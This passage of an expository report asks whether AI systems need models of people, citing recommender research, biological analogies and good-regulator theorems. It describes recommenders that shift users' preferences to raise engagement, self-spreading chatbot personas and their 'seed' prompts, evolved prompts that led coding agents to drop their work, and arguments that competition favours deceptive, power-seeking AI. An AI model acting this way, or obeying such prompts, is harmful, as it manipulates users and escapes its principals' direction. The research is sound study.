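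Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) compares behavioural data to a raw material. Firms treat people's experience as free to take and record more of it than they need to improve their services. They use the extra data to predict people's behaviour and sell the predictions to other businesses, which makes knowledge of people central to the business. Her argument concerns both consent and power, because a firm that profits from accurate predictions has a reason to steer people towards the behaviour it predicted.

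Those who see data as labour object to comparing it with ore, because people create data through what they do, while ore exists before anyone mines it. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, argue that people should be able to earn money from the data they produce, which would also give them a reason to produce better data. Comparing data to labour doesn't imply that the firm knows much about its users, since an employer can pay for each finished piece of work without knowing anything else about the worker.

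The Friends of Attention, a collective that includes artists, scholars and activists, use the term "human fracking", including in their manifesto *Attensity!* (2026). Oil companies pump fluid into rock at high pressure to force out oil that would not flow by itself. The group argues that platforms similarly pump content at people to force out their attention. The claim is mainly about damage, so paying users for their attention would not address it. A platform could discover by trial and error which content extracts the most attention, though a model of each person would help it do so with less waste.

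### Whether users get something worth having

All of these comparisons except labour leave out what people get in return. People use platforms to find things they enjoy and keep up with friends, and they could stop. Kalra takes the drop in use under the random feed as evidence that people value personalisation, but the time people spend on an app doesn't show whether they enjoy it, as with the viewer who finishes a cliff-hanger. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), a study of Twitter, found that users did not prefer the political tweets that its algorithm selected for them. Zielnicki and colleagues can estimate how Netflix's recommendations affect viewing, but they decline to put a precise value on the benefit to viewers.

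Another way to measure a service's value is to ask how much money people would accept to give it up. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students this question and carried out some of their choices. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks and $47 to leave Instagram, if everyone else stayed. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

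These answers are consistent if much of the value comes from not being the only one left out. Each student gains by staying as long as the others stay, but the group might be better off without the app. So the objection is right that users are making a reasonable choice, but their choice doesn't show that the platform makes them better off overall. The result is also an average for students, and may not apply to someone who uses Instagram to run a shop.

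### How a system can change its users

A system rewarded for predicting what people click can do better by improving its predictions or by making people easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. Such a change can be good, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer collisions. But a system might also get better scores by changing people in ways its designers never intended.

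Krueger and colleagues first tested this with a simple game that involves no people. In each round, a learner chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on what it did in the previous round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but always defecting earns −0.5 per round, while always cooperating earns 0. Krueger and colleagues trained their learners to consider only the current round, and as expected, the ordinary ones almost always defected. The researchers then added "population-based training", which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often cooperated, because those that happened to cooperate earned more in later rounds and so were copied.

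The researchers then built a small simulation of a news site. Showing someone an article made that type of user more interested in the topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With population-based training, the recommender's accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of user left. However, the researchers had built the possibility of change into the simulation, and the extra change at a given level of accuracy appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time.

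None of these recommenders had a model of how its users would change. Selecting recommenders by their results was enough to favour those that changed users profitably. This matters for safety because removing a system's information about how people change would not necessarily stop it from changing them. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that a learner would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple game but not on the news site.

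Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose preferences moved towards what they expected the system to offer. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. A recommender that considered only the next choice scored 5.71 for engagement. One that planned for the long term scored 7.49, but moved users much further from their original preferences. Judged by those original preferences, the content users chose scored 1.99 under the first recommender and −0.08 under the second.

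Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict how users' preferences would change, using only records of what the system offered and what people chose. It did almost as well as a method that was given the simulation's true rules. A firm could use such a network to find the most profitable way to change people, or to detect harmful changes before releasing a new recommender. When they penalised changes that they had not classed as safe, the long-term recommender's engagement fell to 5.28, but its content was now worth 6.21 points by users' original preferences. So a model of people can also help protect them, if the firm accepts lower engagement. The researchers note that they chose a setting in which manipulation would increase engagement, and that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways.

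### What happens on real platforms

Field experiments show that ranking can change people's views, though usually only a little. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithm became more engaged and more conservative on some issues. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. But the algorithm didn't detectably change which party they supported or how much more warmly they felt towards it than towards the other party.

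Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people start following accounts the algorithm shows them and keep following them after it is switched off. Kalra's random feed also left political attitudes unchanged. Followed accounts can't explain that result, because users of that app don't usually follow each other. Her survey could rule out changes as small as 5 percentage points, and she concludes that people's existing tastes explain most of what they do online. However, everyone in her experiment had already used the personalised feed, so any lasting effect could have happened before the experiment began.

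Changing the ranking rule can have small effects too. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X that moved hostile political posts up or down people's feeds. Seeing more of these posts made people about 2 points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing fewer made them about 2 points warmer, according to Northeastern University. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found in a controlled experiment that personalisation and rewards for engagement together made audiences more polarised.

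*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a platform could reduce polarisation without losing its users' attention. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, most of which favoured posts likely to bridge political divides. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties by about 1.5 points out of 100. Active use rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. People given the alternatives also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

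These experiments show that an algorithm trained for engagement can change people, but they don't show that it does so because the changes increase engagement, which is what happened in the simulations. To show that, researchers would need evidence that users became easier to predict or satisfy, and that the system's training had favoured recommendations with this effect. Luo and colleagues' results fit a simpler explanation, in which people already liked celebrity videos and the system had only just detected this preference.

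### What AI developers take from people

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of which people wrote for other reasons. They then pay people to write good answers or say which of two answers is better, and train the model to produce answers that score well. Many also train on users' conversations, often unless the user opts out. A company can copy text without knowing anything about who wrote it. It needs to know a little more about raters, such as who understands chemistry, but can learn that from the quality of their work.

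Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable public text. They projected that developers would be training on all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032 if earlier trends continued. Developers could still train on the same text repeatedly after that, but they could no longer improve their models just by adding more public text.

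One alternative is to train on tasks that software can check. For DeepSeek-R1 (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had a language model attempt maths and programming problems and rewarded correct answers, without using human ratings or worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. This method greatly reduces the need for human help in fields where answers are easy to check. It helps less with judging whether a letter of condolence is tactful. DeepSeek's model had also already learned language from human text.

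Developers can also have models write new training text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues found that models get worse over successive generations when each one trains on the previous one's output, and that they lose rare material first. Later work found that developers can largely avoid this by keeping the human text and adding the generated text to it. Synthetic data therefore reduces the need for new human text but can't yet fully replace it. Developers in 2026 probably need less new human data for each improvement in mathematics or programming than they did a few years ago, but they still need people for the text that models start from, for news of recent events, and for judgments that software can't check.

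AI may also reduce how much people publish. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that many websites fund their content with adverts on the same page. A chatbot can extract the information without the adverts, so the website has less reason to produce more. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't measure this effect. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found direct evidence of a decline on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen by about 25% compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT.

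Many of those questions presumably went to chatbots instead. This deprived the public of a source of data and gave the companies that run the chatbots private records of what people ask and how they respond to the answers. Those records are useful, but they are a poor replacement for the solutions that experienced programmers once posted publicly.

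## Do organisms need a model of what they exploit?

Writers who compare AI systems to parasites or livestock raise the question of how much an organism has to know about what it exploits, which biology can help answer. Many organisms live off their surroundings, or off one another, with far less information than a video platform keeps about its users.

### A bacterium swimming towards food

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can swim towards sugar without sensing which direction the sugar is in. It alternates between "runs", in which it swims fairly straight, and "tumbles", which turn it in a roughly random direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, an average run lasts about a second and covers 35 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), while a tumble lasts about a tenth of a second. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* explains that the cell directs its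 movement by comparing the current concentration of a chemical with the concentration shortly before. It runs if the concentration is rising and tumbles if it isn't.

Suppose a bacterium's runs towards sugar last 1.2 seconds on average and its runs away last 0.8 seconds. After one average run in each direction, it is about 14 micrometres closer. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* calls this a "biased random walk". The bacterium needs only a brief memory of the sugar concentration. It has no map and no information about where the sugar came from or whether there will be more.

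### A bird leaving a bush

A bird feeding on berries has to decide when to leave one bush for the next. The longer it stays, the more slowly it finds berries, but flying to another bush takes time. According to the ecologist Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, set out in *The exploration-exploitation trade-off in a foraging task*, the bird should leave when its rate of finding food drops to the best average rate it can get over the whole area, counting travel time.

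This invented example compares two areas, one where flights between bushes take two minutes and one where they take six.

| Minutes on each bush | Berries found in the last minute | Total berries per bush | Berries per minute, two-minute flights | Berries per minute, six-minute flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 6 | 24 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 28 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
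| 5 | 2 | 30 | 4.3 | 2.7 |

With two-minute flights, the bird does best by leaving after three minutes. A fourth minute would yield only 4 berries, less than its overall average of 4.8 per minute. With six-minute flights, its average is at most 2.8, so it does best by staying for the fourth minute and then leaving.

The equation in *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* shows that the bird can follow this rule by comparing its current rate with its average rate. It can learn the average from its own meals, just as the simple recommender learned its score for cookery videos. It doesn't need to know how many berries a bush holds. It could even ignore the average and always leave after three minutes, and it would still get about 95% of the best possible rate in the area with six-minute flights.

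Animals may use such shortcuts. Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons*, list several from earlier research, including leaving a patch after a fixed time, a fixed number of items, or a spell without food. However, *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations* reports that models based on Charnov's theorem were better than three simple rules at predicting when mice would leave. So some animals seem to keep track of how rich their surroundings are.

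### A fungus that changes how ants behave

Some fungi of the genus *Ophiocordyceps* get ants to carry them to a good place for spreading spores. *Evaluating the tradeoffs of a generalist parasitoid fungus, Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* describes how an infected ant wanders about and falls over in convulsions, then climbs a plant and bites the underside of a leaf or twig. After the ant dies, the fungus grows out of the back of its head and eventually drops spores onto the forest floor, where they can infect more ants. According to *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection*, the ant's "death grip" has no apparent purpose except to help the fungus reproduce, which counts against other possible explanations, such as a defence by the ant or a side effect of illness.

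The fungus has no brain and makes no plans, but natural selection can still produce effective manipulation. Suppose one fungus in a thousand has a mutation that makes dying ants climb slightly higher, and that this strain infects 10% more ants per generation than the others. After 73 generations, it makes up more than half of the population. Further mutations can then improve the manipulation. Nothing has to predict that climbing will help, because the strains that make ants climb higher leave more descendants.

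But selection can take many generations to produce each improvement, and most mutations do nothing useful. The resulting skill is also narrow. *Species-specific ant brain manipulation by a specialized fungal parasite* reports laboratory experiments in which one of these fungi killed every ant species tested, but changed the behaviour only of those it infects in nature. The fungus did react to its host, secreting different chemicals near the brains of different species. *Genetic Underpinnings of Host Manipulation by Ophiocordyceps as Revealed by Comparative Transcriptomics* cites several reports that each species of fungus manipulates a single species of ant. A parasite with a model of ant brains might work out what to secrete in an unfamiliar species. Without one, the fungus can manipulate a new host only if its existing chemicals happen to work or further selection produces better ones.

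Cuckoos rely on a host's behaviour rather than its brain chemistry. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest calls so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood, and the warblers respond by bringing more food. The chick doesn't need to know what the warblers believe. But some host species have evolved to throw out eggs that look wrong, which favours cuckoos that lay more convincing ones.

### Farming by ants and by people

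Leafcutter ants grow a fungus on chewed leaves, clear away mould and eat the crop. Other ants protect aphids from predators and drink the sugary liquid the aphids produce. Ants have been growing fungus for tens of millions of years. As far as biologists can tell, each ant responds to smells and touch in largely inherited ways, without planning the harvest.

People have been farming for only about 10,000 years, but they can start farming a new species within decades, as they did with salmon. A farmer can predict that a cow will panic if separated from the herd, or try a new feed and reason about why it failed. But people also relied on selection, breeding from the tamest or most productive animals for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

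Breeding has changed farm animals to suit farmers. The engineer Eric Drexler (2026) points out in *The Resource Frame* that dairy cattle produce far more milk than their wild ancestors but need people to manage them. A farmer can therefore get more from an animal either by understanding it better or by making it easier to use.

### Does an adaptation count as a model?

In one sense, even *E. coli* carries information about its environment. The cell averages its measurements over about a tenth of a second. *Theory for the optimal detection of time-varying signals in cellular sensing systems* calculates that this averaging time is necessary and sufficient for sensing gradients so shallow that the concentration changes by well under 1% during a typical run. A scientist who knew only the cell's timing could therefore infer something about the conditions its ancestors lived in. The biologist Richard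 Dawkins has similarly described an animal's genes as a record of past environments.

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a related dispute about what counts as cognition. Some researchers think that a bacterium's search for food and human reasoning differ only in degree. Others think cognition requires a particular structure or the ability to represent things, and warn that a looser definition would cover anything that responds to its surroundings. The paper favours treating cognition as a matter of degree, but it doesn't credit every organism that solves a problem with representations. A slime mould, for example, can connect food sources by short routes, growing a network of tubes and reinforcing some of them. The paper attributes this solution to the growth and the experimenters' layout, and says that the organism doesn't compute it "in any representational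 sense".

What a system can do with its information matters more than what we call it. The ant fungus has inherited chemicals that worked, but failed strains left no record of how ants responded to other chemicals, so nobody could use the fungus alone to predict the effect of a new chemical. A model of people, as defined earlier, has to cover their responses to a range of possible actions. A fixed adaptation is therefore not a model, and neither is the recommender's fixed rule "show kittens".

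Selection can also produce things that build models, such as human brains. AI training may do this more efficiently than evolution. Drexler notes that an organism that fails to reproduce contributes nothing further, whereas even a poor intermediate version of a neural network provides information about how to improve it. So an AI that starts with crude habits for dealing with people may soon lose them if training rewards something better.

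### What changes when the resource is a person

Each of these organisms has a rough counterpart among systems that deal with people. The AI examples here are invented.

| Organism | What it uses | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Whether conditions have just improved | A program that keeps changing an advert in the same way while clicks rise |
| Foraging bird | Its current and average returns | A fundraising agent that moves to the next town when donations drop below its average |
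| Ant fungus or cuckoo | A trigger that works on particular hosts | A scam message that criminals reuse because it made money |
| Farming ants | Inherited routines for looking after a crop or livestock | A loyalty scheme that gives every regular customer the same reward |
| Human farmer | Predictions about animals, as well as selective breeding | A platform that predicts what will bring each user back |

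Only the platform in the last row needs a model of people. The others can all make money without one, at least for a while.

But sugar doesn't respond to the bacterium, and a bush's berries don't become harder to find because the bird has visited. Ants and reed warblers can evolve defences, but this takes generations. People can notice what is happening, warn each other and change the rules within days. If people in one town warn the next about an aggressive fundraiser, the agent's past average will be a poor guide to its results there, and it would do better if it could predict what makes people complain.

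Software can make up for some of this with speed. A firm can test thousands of messages in a day, while the fungus needs a new generation of infections for each round of selection. Selection is therefore a good substitute for modelling when trials take few resources and people barely notice the failures, as with a dull video in a feed, but a poor one when a few failed attempts at fraud would start a police investigation.

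### A simulated parasite

In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) use game theory to ask whether a chatbot could live off its user's information. They describe a cycle in which a person asks a chatbot for answers instead of finding them directly. The chatbot learns about the person and their surroundings, and its answers become more convincing. Meanwhile, the person gets worse at finding things out without it, and so relies on it more.

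The simulation has three players: a user, a machine and the user's environment. Each is in one of two states. For example, the user either has good knowledge of a task or doesn't. Formulas set each player's chance of changing state, depending on its own state and on the other players. The simulation uses Q-learning, a model-free method that isn't given these formulas.

Hu-Bolz and Stovold measure how unpredictable each player is (its "entropy"), how much one player's state reveals about another's (their "mutual information"), and how much one player's past helps to predict what another will do next ("transfer entropy"). In the parasitic case, mutual information between user and machine rises and then falls. The machine becomes more predictable while the user does not, and information flows mainly from the user to the machine. Hu-Bolz and Stovold conclude that the machine attends to the user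 just long enough to learn to predict them, then settles into a routine.

This may not be an example of a temporary model, because Hu-Bolz and Stovold's settings allow a simpler explanation. They made the user respond very little to the machine, and made the machine's next state depend heavily on its current one. Mutual information can't be greater than the entropy of either player, so it has to fall if the machine almost stops changing, whether or not the machine has learned anything. The machine would be a parasite only if it left the user worse off, and the one-way flow of information doesn't show that. Hu-Bolz and Stovold say they have not yet calibrated their model with real data, and plan studies with users to do so.

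### AI personas that spread

Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, looked for parasites in real chatbot conversations. She describes "Spiral Personas", chatbot characters that talk about spirals, consciousness and their own awakening. A typical user reports having "awakened" an AI and starts posting its manifestos online. Many users then share "seeds", prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, or "spores", files for restoring a particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, and about half produced the kind of persona she was looking for.

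She found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase that April, mostly involving OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The cases became less common in August, which she thinks was probably because OpenAI retired the model. She classes most of the personas as parasitic because they reinforce users' false beliefs, but she also describes harmless cases and some in which a persona may have prevented a suicide.

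Her evidence shows that the pattern exists, but not how common or harmful it is. She searched by hand through hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found few full transcripts. Searching public posts also over-represents personas whose users spread them, since someone who talks to one privately leaves no posts to find. She mostly left out the details of users' delusions, partly to protect their privacy, so readers can't check how she judged harm.

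One commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that the users may just be trying to help what they believe is a conscious being in trouble. On this view, their altruism is misguided, and studying their beliefs would be more useful than comparing them to infected hosts. Lopez replied that a parasite can harm a willing host, and that many of these users were also motivated by a sense of importance the AI had encouraged. Both could be right, since a person's kindness may be what allows a harmful idea to spread.

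Lopez thinks the personas might be deliberately recruiting people, but that in most cases they are more likely just patterns that happen to get people to pass them on. If so, they can spread without the AI planning anything or predicting what a user will do. But the persuasive text comes from a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing, so the patterns may still depend on a lot of knowledge about people.

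Raymond Douglas argues in *Persona Parasitology* that the parasite is the pattern of information, and the persona is only a symptom. A persona could sincerely mean well and still be part of a pattern that harms people. He expects patterns that depend on a long relationship to be fairly mild, because they need a user who can keep talking. Patterns that spread through AI training data could do more harm, since the user only has to upload some text once.

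Personas can survive in training data. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) elicited a version of Sydney, the persona of an early Microsoft chatbot, by telling later models "You are Sydney". This doesn't show that the persona harms anyone or spreads by itself. Douglas predicted that distinct strains would appear for different routes of transmission, and said it would count against strong selection if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026.

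There is better experimental evidence on how ideas spread between AI systems. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six AI coding agents a prompt that promoted a cause, such as whale welfare or AI supremacy, and told the agent to win over the others. They created these prompts by having a language model rewrite candidates over several generations, based on scores for how well each one spread. Some prompts got other agents to abandon their work and take up the cause.

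Like the fungus, the prompts were specialized. Those bred in a team where the first agent could message everyone spread poorly when that agent could message only one other. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning made agents almost immune. The experiments had no human hosts, but they show that selection can produce contagious messages.

### Selection among AI systems

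A broader argument holds that competition could favour whole AI systems that gain influence at people's expense. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection applies to any systems that compete and vary, and that it usually favours selfishness towards other species. He expects competition between companies and between militaries to produce AI agents that replace workers, deceive others and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses "selfish" to describe traits that extend AI's influence at human expense. An AI could have such traits without modelling people.

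*The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) simulates a social network in which an evolutionary algorithm adjusts how agents send messages. The agents representing AI got between 80% and 95% of the views, and agents designed for propaganda typically convinced half of the simulated humans of an extreme belief. But the researchers had given the AI agents faster messaging, faster evolution and more influence over recommendations, so the simulation shows how much these advantages could matter if real AI systems had them.

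Drexler thinks arguments like Hendrycks's rely on intuitions from biology. Every intelligent animal descends from organisms that had to survive and find resources. AI training instead selects for doing tasks well, and developers can copy, pause or replace a system whether or not it has tried to preserve itself. So Drexler doesn't expect AI systems to want to survive or exploit their surroundings by default. He recommends thinking of AI as a resource that people can organise. Separate systems would propose plans, carry out limited tasks and check the results, while people would make the decisions.

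Drexler compares AI development to breeding domestic animals, since developers and customers choose the systems that are useful and pleasing. This reverses the usual analogy, with AI as the livestock and people as the farmers. AI in that position could still know a lot about people. Dogs are unusually good at following human gestures, and domestication may be part of the reason. Information about what people like would similarly help a system that they select for pleasing them. Drexler warns that systems could become so good at giving people what they seem to want that they damage people's judgment and independence.

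One reply is that competition could recreate the pressures that Drexler says are missing. He accepts that AI systems can pursue goals of their own in some conditions, for example because they imitate people in their training data or because a company is maximising profit. He argues that developers and governments can deal with these conditions. He also argues, correctly, that a single workable safe design disproves the claim that all capable AI must be dangerous, but this doesn't show that companies will choose the safe design if a riskier one makes more money.

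Customers may also reward traits that no developer intended. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, many users were distressed and campaigned for its return. According to Lopez, the company restored it within days. GPT-4o didn't need to plan this or want to survive. If users' attachment makes companies keep a model running, selection will favour models that people become attached to.

The pressure to model people would be stronger if an AI's survival depended on its own actions. Solé and colleagues define agency roughly this way, and say that current AI systems have little of it. Suppose people set up AI agents that had to pay for their own computing, and the most profitable ones could fund copies of themselves. Agents that earned too little would stop running, much as animals that find too little food die. Some might survive for a time by repeating offers that had worked before. But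 as customers learned to recognise those offers, agents that could predict what people would accept next would do better.

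## Does mathematics show that a capable agent must contain a model of people?

Some researchers have claimed that anything good enough at controlling its surroundings must contain a model of them. If that were a mathematical fact, an AI that dealt with people would need a model of them, however its developers trained it. The best-known theorem of this kind proves much less than the title of its paper suggests. Newer theorems do prove that an agent must have a model, but only if it can achieve a wide range of goals over several steps.

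### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that successful control requires a model of the system being controlled. They hoped this would give brain science a theoretical basis. A brain regulates its owner's chances of survival, so by their argument it must model its owner's environment.

In their set-up, a system is in some state S, a regulator makes some response R, and S and R together determine the outcome Z. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, the bird's path is part of the system, the hunter's brain is the regulator, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

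Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the sum is over all outcomes. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if it is as uncertain as a fair coin toss.

In this invented example, the regulator is an online shop's sales program. A customer is equally likely to be hurried, curious or annoyed, and the program chooses what to do.

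| Customer | Short pitch | Demonstration | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | Buys | Leaves | Leaves |
| Curious | Buys | Buys | Leaves |
| Annoyed | Leaves | Leaves | Buys |

If the program gives everyone the short pitch, two-thirds of customers buy and the entropy is 0.92 bits. If it apologises to the annoyed customers instead, everyone buys, so the entropy falls to zero.

The proof relies on the fact that entropy falls whenever a common outcome becomes more common at the expense of a rarer one. Suppose the program sometimes gives hurried customers a pitch and sometimes a demonstration, so that some buy and some leave. It could lower the entropy by sticking to whichever response leads to the more common outcome. An optimal program must therefore get the same outcome every time it meets the same kind of customer. It could still choose at random between a pitch and a demonstration for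 curious customers, because both lead to a sale. Conant and Ashby regard this randomness as unnecessary complexity, and without it each kind of customer gets exactly one response.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator responds as a function of the system's state, R = h(S), which is what Conant and Ashby mean by calling it a model. They accept that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, so the "every" in their title is too strong even by their own definition.

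### Why a good regulator may have no model

Suppose the shop also lets the program offer half price, and every customer accepts. A program that always offers half price is optimal and never chooses at random. Its response is a function of the customer's state only in the trivial sense that it is the same for everyone, so the program would count as a model of the customers even if it had no information about them. The shop would make less on each sale, but the theorem concerns only how predictable the outcome is, and the outcome would also have zero entropy if the program drove every customer away.

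Thobani makes the same point in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* with the example of a golfer on ground that slopes so that every putt goes in. The simplest regulator holds the putter at one arbitrary angle, such as 63 degrees. That angle contains no information about where the hole is.

The proof also leaves out the difficult part of the task, which is working out the system's state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that Conant and Ashby describe a regulator that has only indirect information about the state, but their proof assumes it has perfect information. In the shop, the program would already have been told which customers are annoyed. Wentworth shows that the theorem still holds if the program receives only the customers' messages, provided they contain enough information to work out each customer's state. The simplest optimal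 program then behaves as if it worked out the state before choosing a response. But it may not do this internally, since a list pairing each possible message with a response would produce the same behaviour.

Conant and Ashby also argue that regulators do better by responding to the causes of a disturbance than by waiting for its effects. A cow's brain generates more heat if the cow's blood cools. But if icy air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin trigger the extra heat before its blood cools. Similarly, a program that apologises only after a complaint can't prevent it. To act earlier, the program needs a warning sign, such as a customer typing in capitals, but it could respond to the sign automatically, without predicting anything.

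### What would force a regulator to keep a model

Wentworth's main repair adds a delay. The regulator receives some information, selects what to store, and only later receives its task, which Wentworth calls a "game".

Suppose the sales program has chatted with two customers, Dana and Eli. Based on what they wrote, there is a 70% chance that Dana is curious and a 60% chance that Eli is. If the program only has to decide whether to show them a demonstration, which is worthwhile for anyone more likely than not to be curious, it can store the same note about both. But if it may also have to decide whom to invite to an expensive product trial, which is worthwhile only if the chance is above 65%, it has to store different notes. With enough possible tasks, any difference in the probabilities will matter for at least one, so the program has to store the probabilities themselves.

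Wentworth proves that, under four conditions, a regulator has to store exactly this information, the probability of each possible state given the evidence. The regulator must make the best possible decisions, receive information in stages and keep some of it until it decides, and store as little as it can. The later information must also be able to select from a wide enough range of tasks.

These conditions are demanding. Because storage is cheap, a real program could keep whole conversations and search them when it got a task. It would then need no summary of Dana, though it would still have to interpret the conversation. The stored probabilities are also only part of a model of people, because they don't cover how Dana would respond to an offer. But the proof does show that not knowing what the information will be for is a good reason to keep a model. A firm that may want many things from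 its customers has to keep information that a firm wanting only one thing could throw away.

### The internal model principle

In the 1970s, control engineers developed the internal model principle, a group of results related to the good regulator theorem but more rigorous. They concern a controller that protects something from outside disturbances. Thobani examines a general version with four assumptions. The first is that the state of the disturbance determines the states of everything else. The second is that the controller's full history contains enough information to work out how the disturbance began. The third is that the controller eventually keeps things in a good state. The fourth is that, while it does so, it runs by itself because there are no errors to correct.

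These assumptions imply that the controller changes according to a rule of its own and that each state of the disturbance corresponds to a different state of the controller. This rules out the golfer's fixed putter if the hole moves, because the putter would have to move too. Thobani argues that the definition still covers things that clearly have no model.

A bicycle with suspension satisfies all the assumptions if the bumps in the road get smaller according to a fixed rule until the ground is level. Each height of the ground under the front wheel corresponds to a different length of the spring. But the spring has information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it, so nobody could use it to predict the next stretch of road.

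Engineers could respond by requiring the controller to keep matching the disturbance after losing contact with it. Thobani replies with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of later waves. If it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. The rock also gives off radiation in a reliable pattern, which serves as a clock. Its position shows whether the first wave was high or low, and its clock shows how many waves have arrived since. If the rock is on the beach and five more waves have come in, the latest one was low. The rock's states keep matching the waves without further contact, but nothing uses the match.

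Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions about something, and that an agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its actions.

### Beliefs that an observer assigns

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, even if the regulator can observe that environment only partly.

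Suppose a customer-service chatbot has two settings, "carry on" and "apologise". The customer is either calm or irritated, and stays as long as the chatbot's setting suits her mood. An observer can list the combinations from which things will continue to go well: "carry on" with a calm customer and "apologise" with an irritated one. The observer can then interpret the "apologise" setting as a belief that the customer is irritated. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs assigned in this way always change consistently when new information arrives. The belief assigned to the chatbot's new setting will fit whatever the chatbot could learn from the customer's next message.

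The theorem covers every good regulator because the beliefs an observer attributes to a regulator can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can say only that it believes the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. Unlike a detective, the doorstop never updates this belief in response to new evidence. Virgo and colleagues say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that their theorem doesn't imply that designers should start by building a model. A program that offers everyone half price can also be described as having a belief that never changes, so this theorem can't show that an AI needs any real information about people.

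### General agents contain world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, avoid this problem by asking what an agent must have learned about how its environment works. In their setup, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current one. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability, P(s′ | s, a). A world model is a set of estimates of these transition probabilities. If the states include how people respond to the agent, the estimates are a model of people in this report's sense.

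Richens and colleagues also assume that these probabilities never change (the environment is "stationary") and that the agent can get from any state to any other (the environment is "communicating").

A goal is a state to reach, either straight away or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, and the number of steps is the goal's depth, n. An office assistant that must get a manager's approval, then a colleague's dates, and then a signed booking form has a goal of depth 3. Goals can also be alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer.

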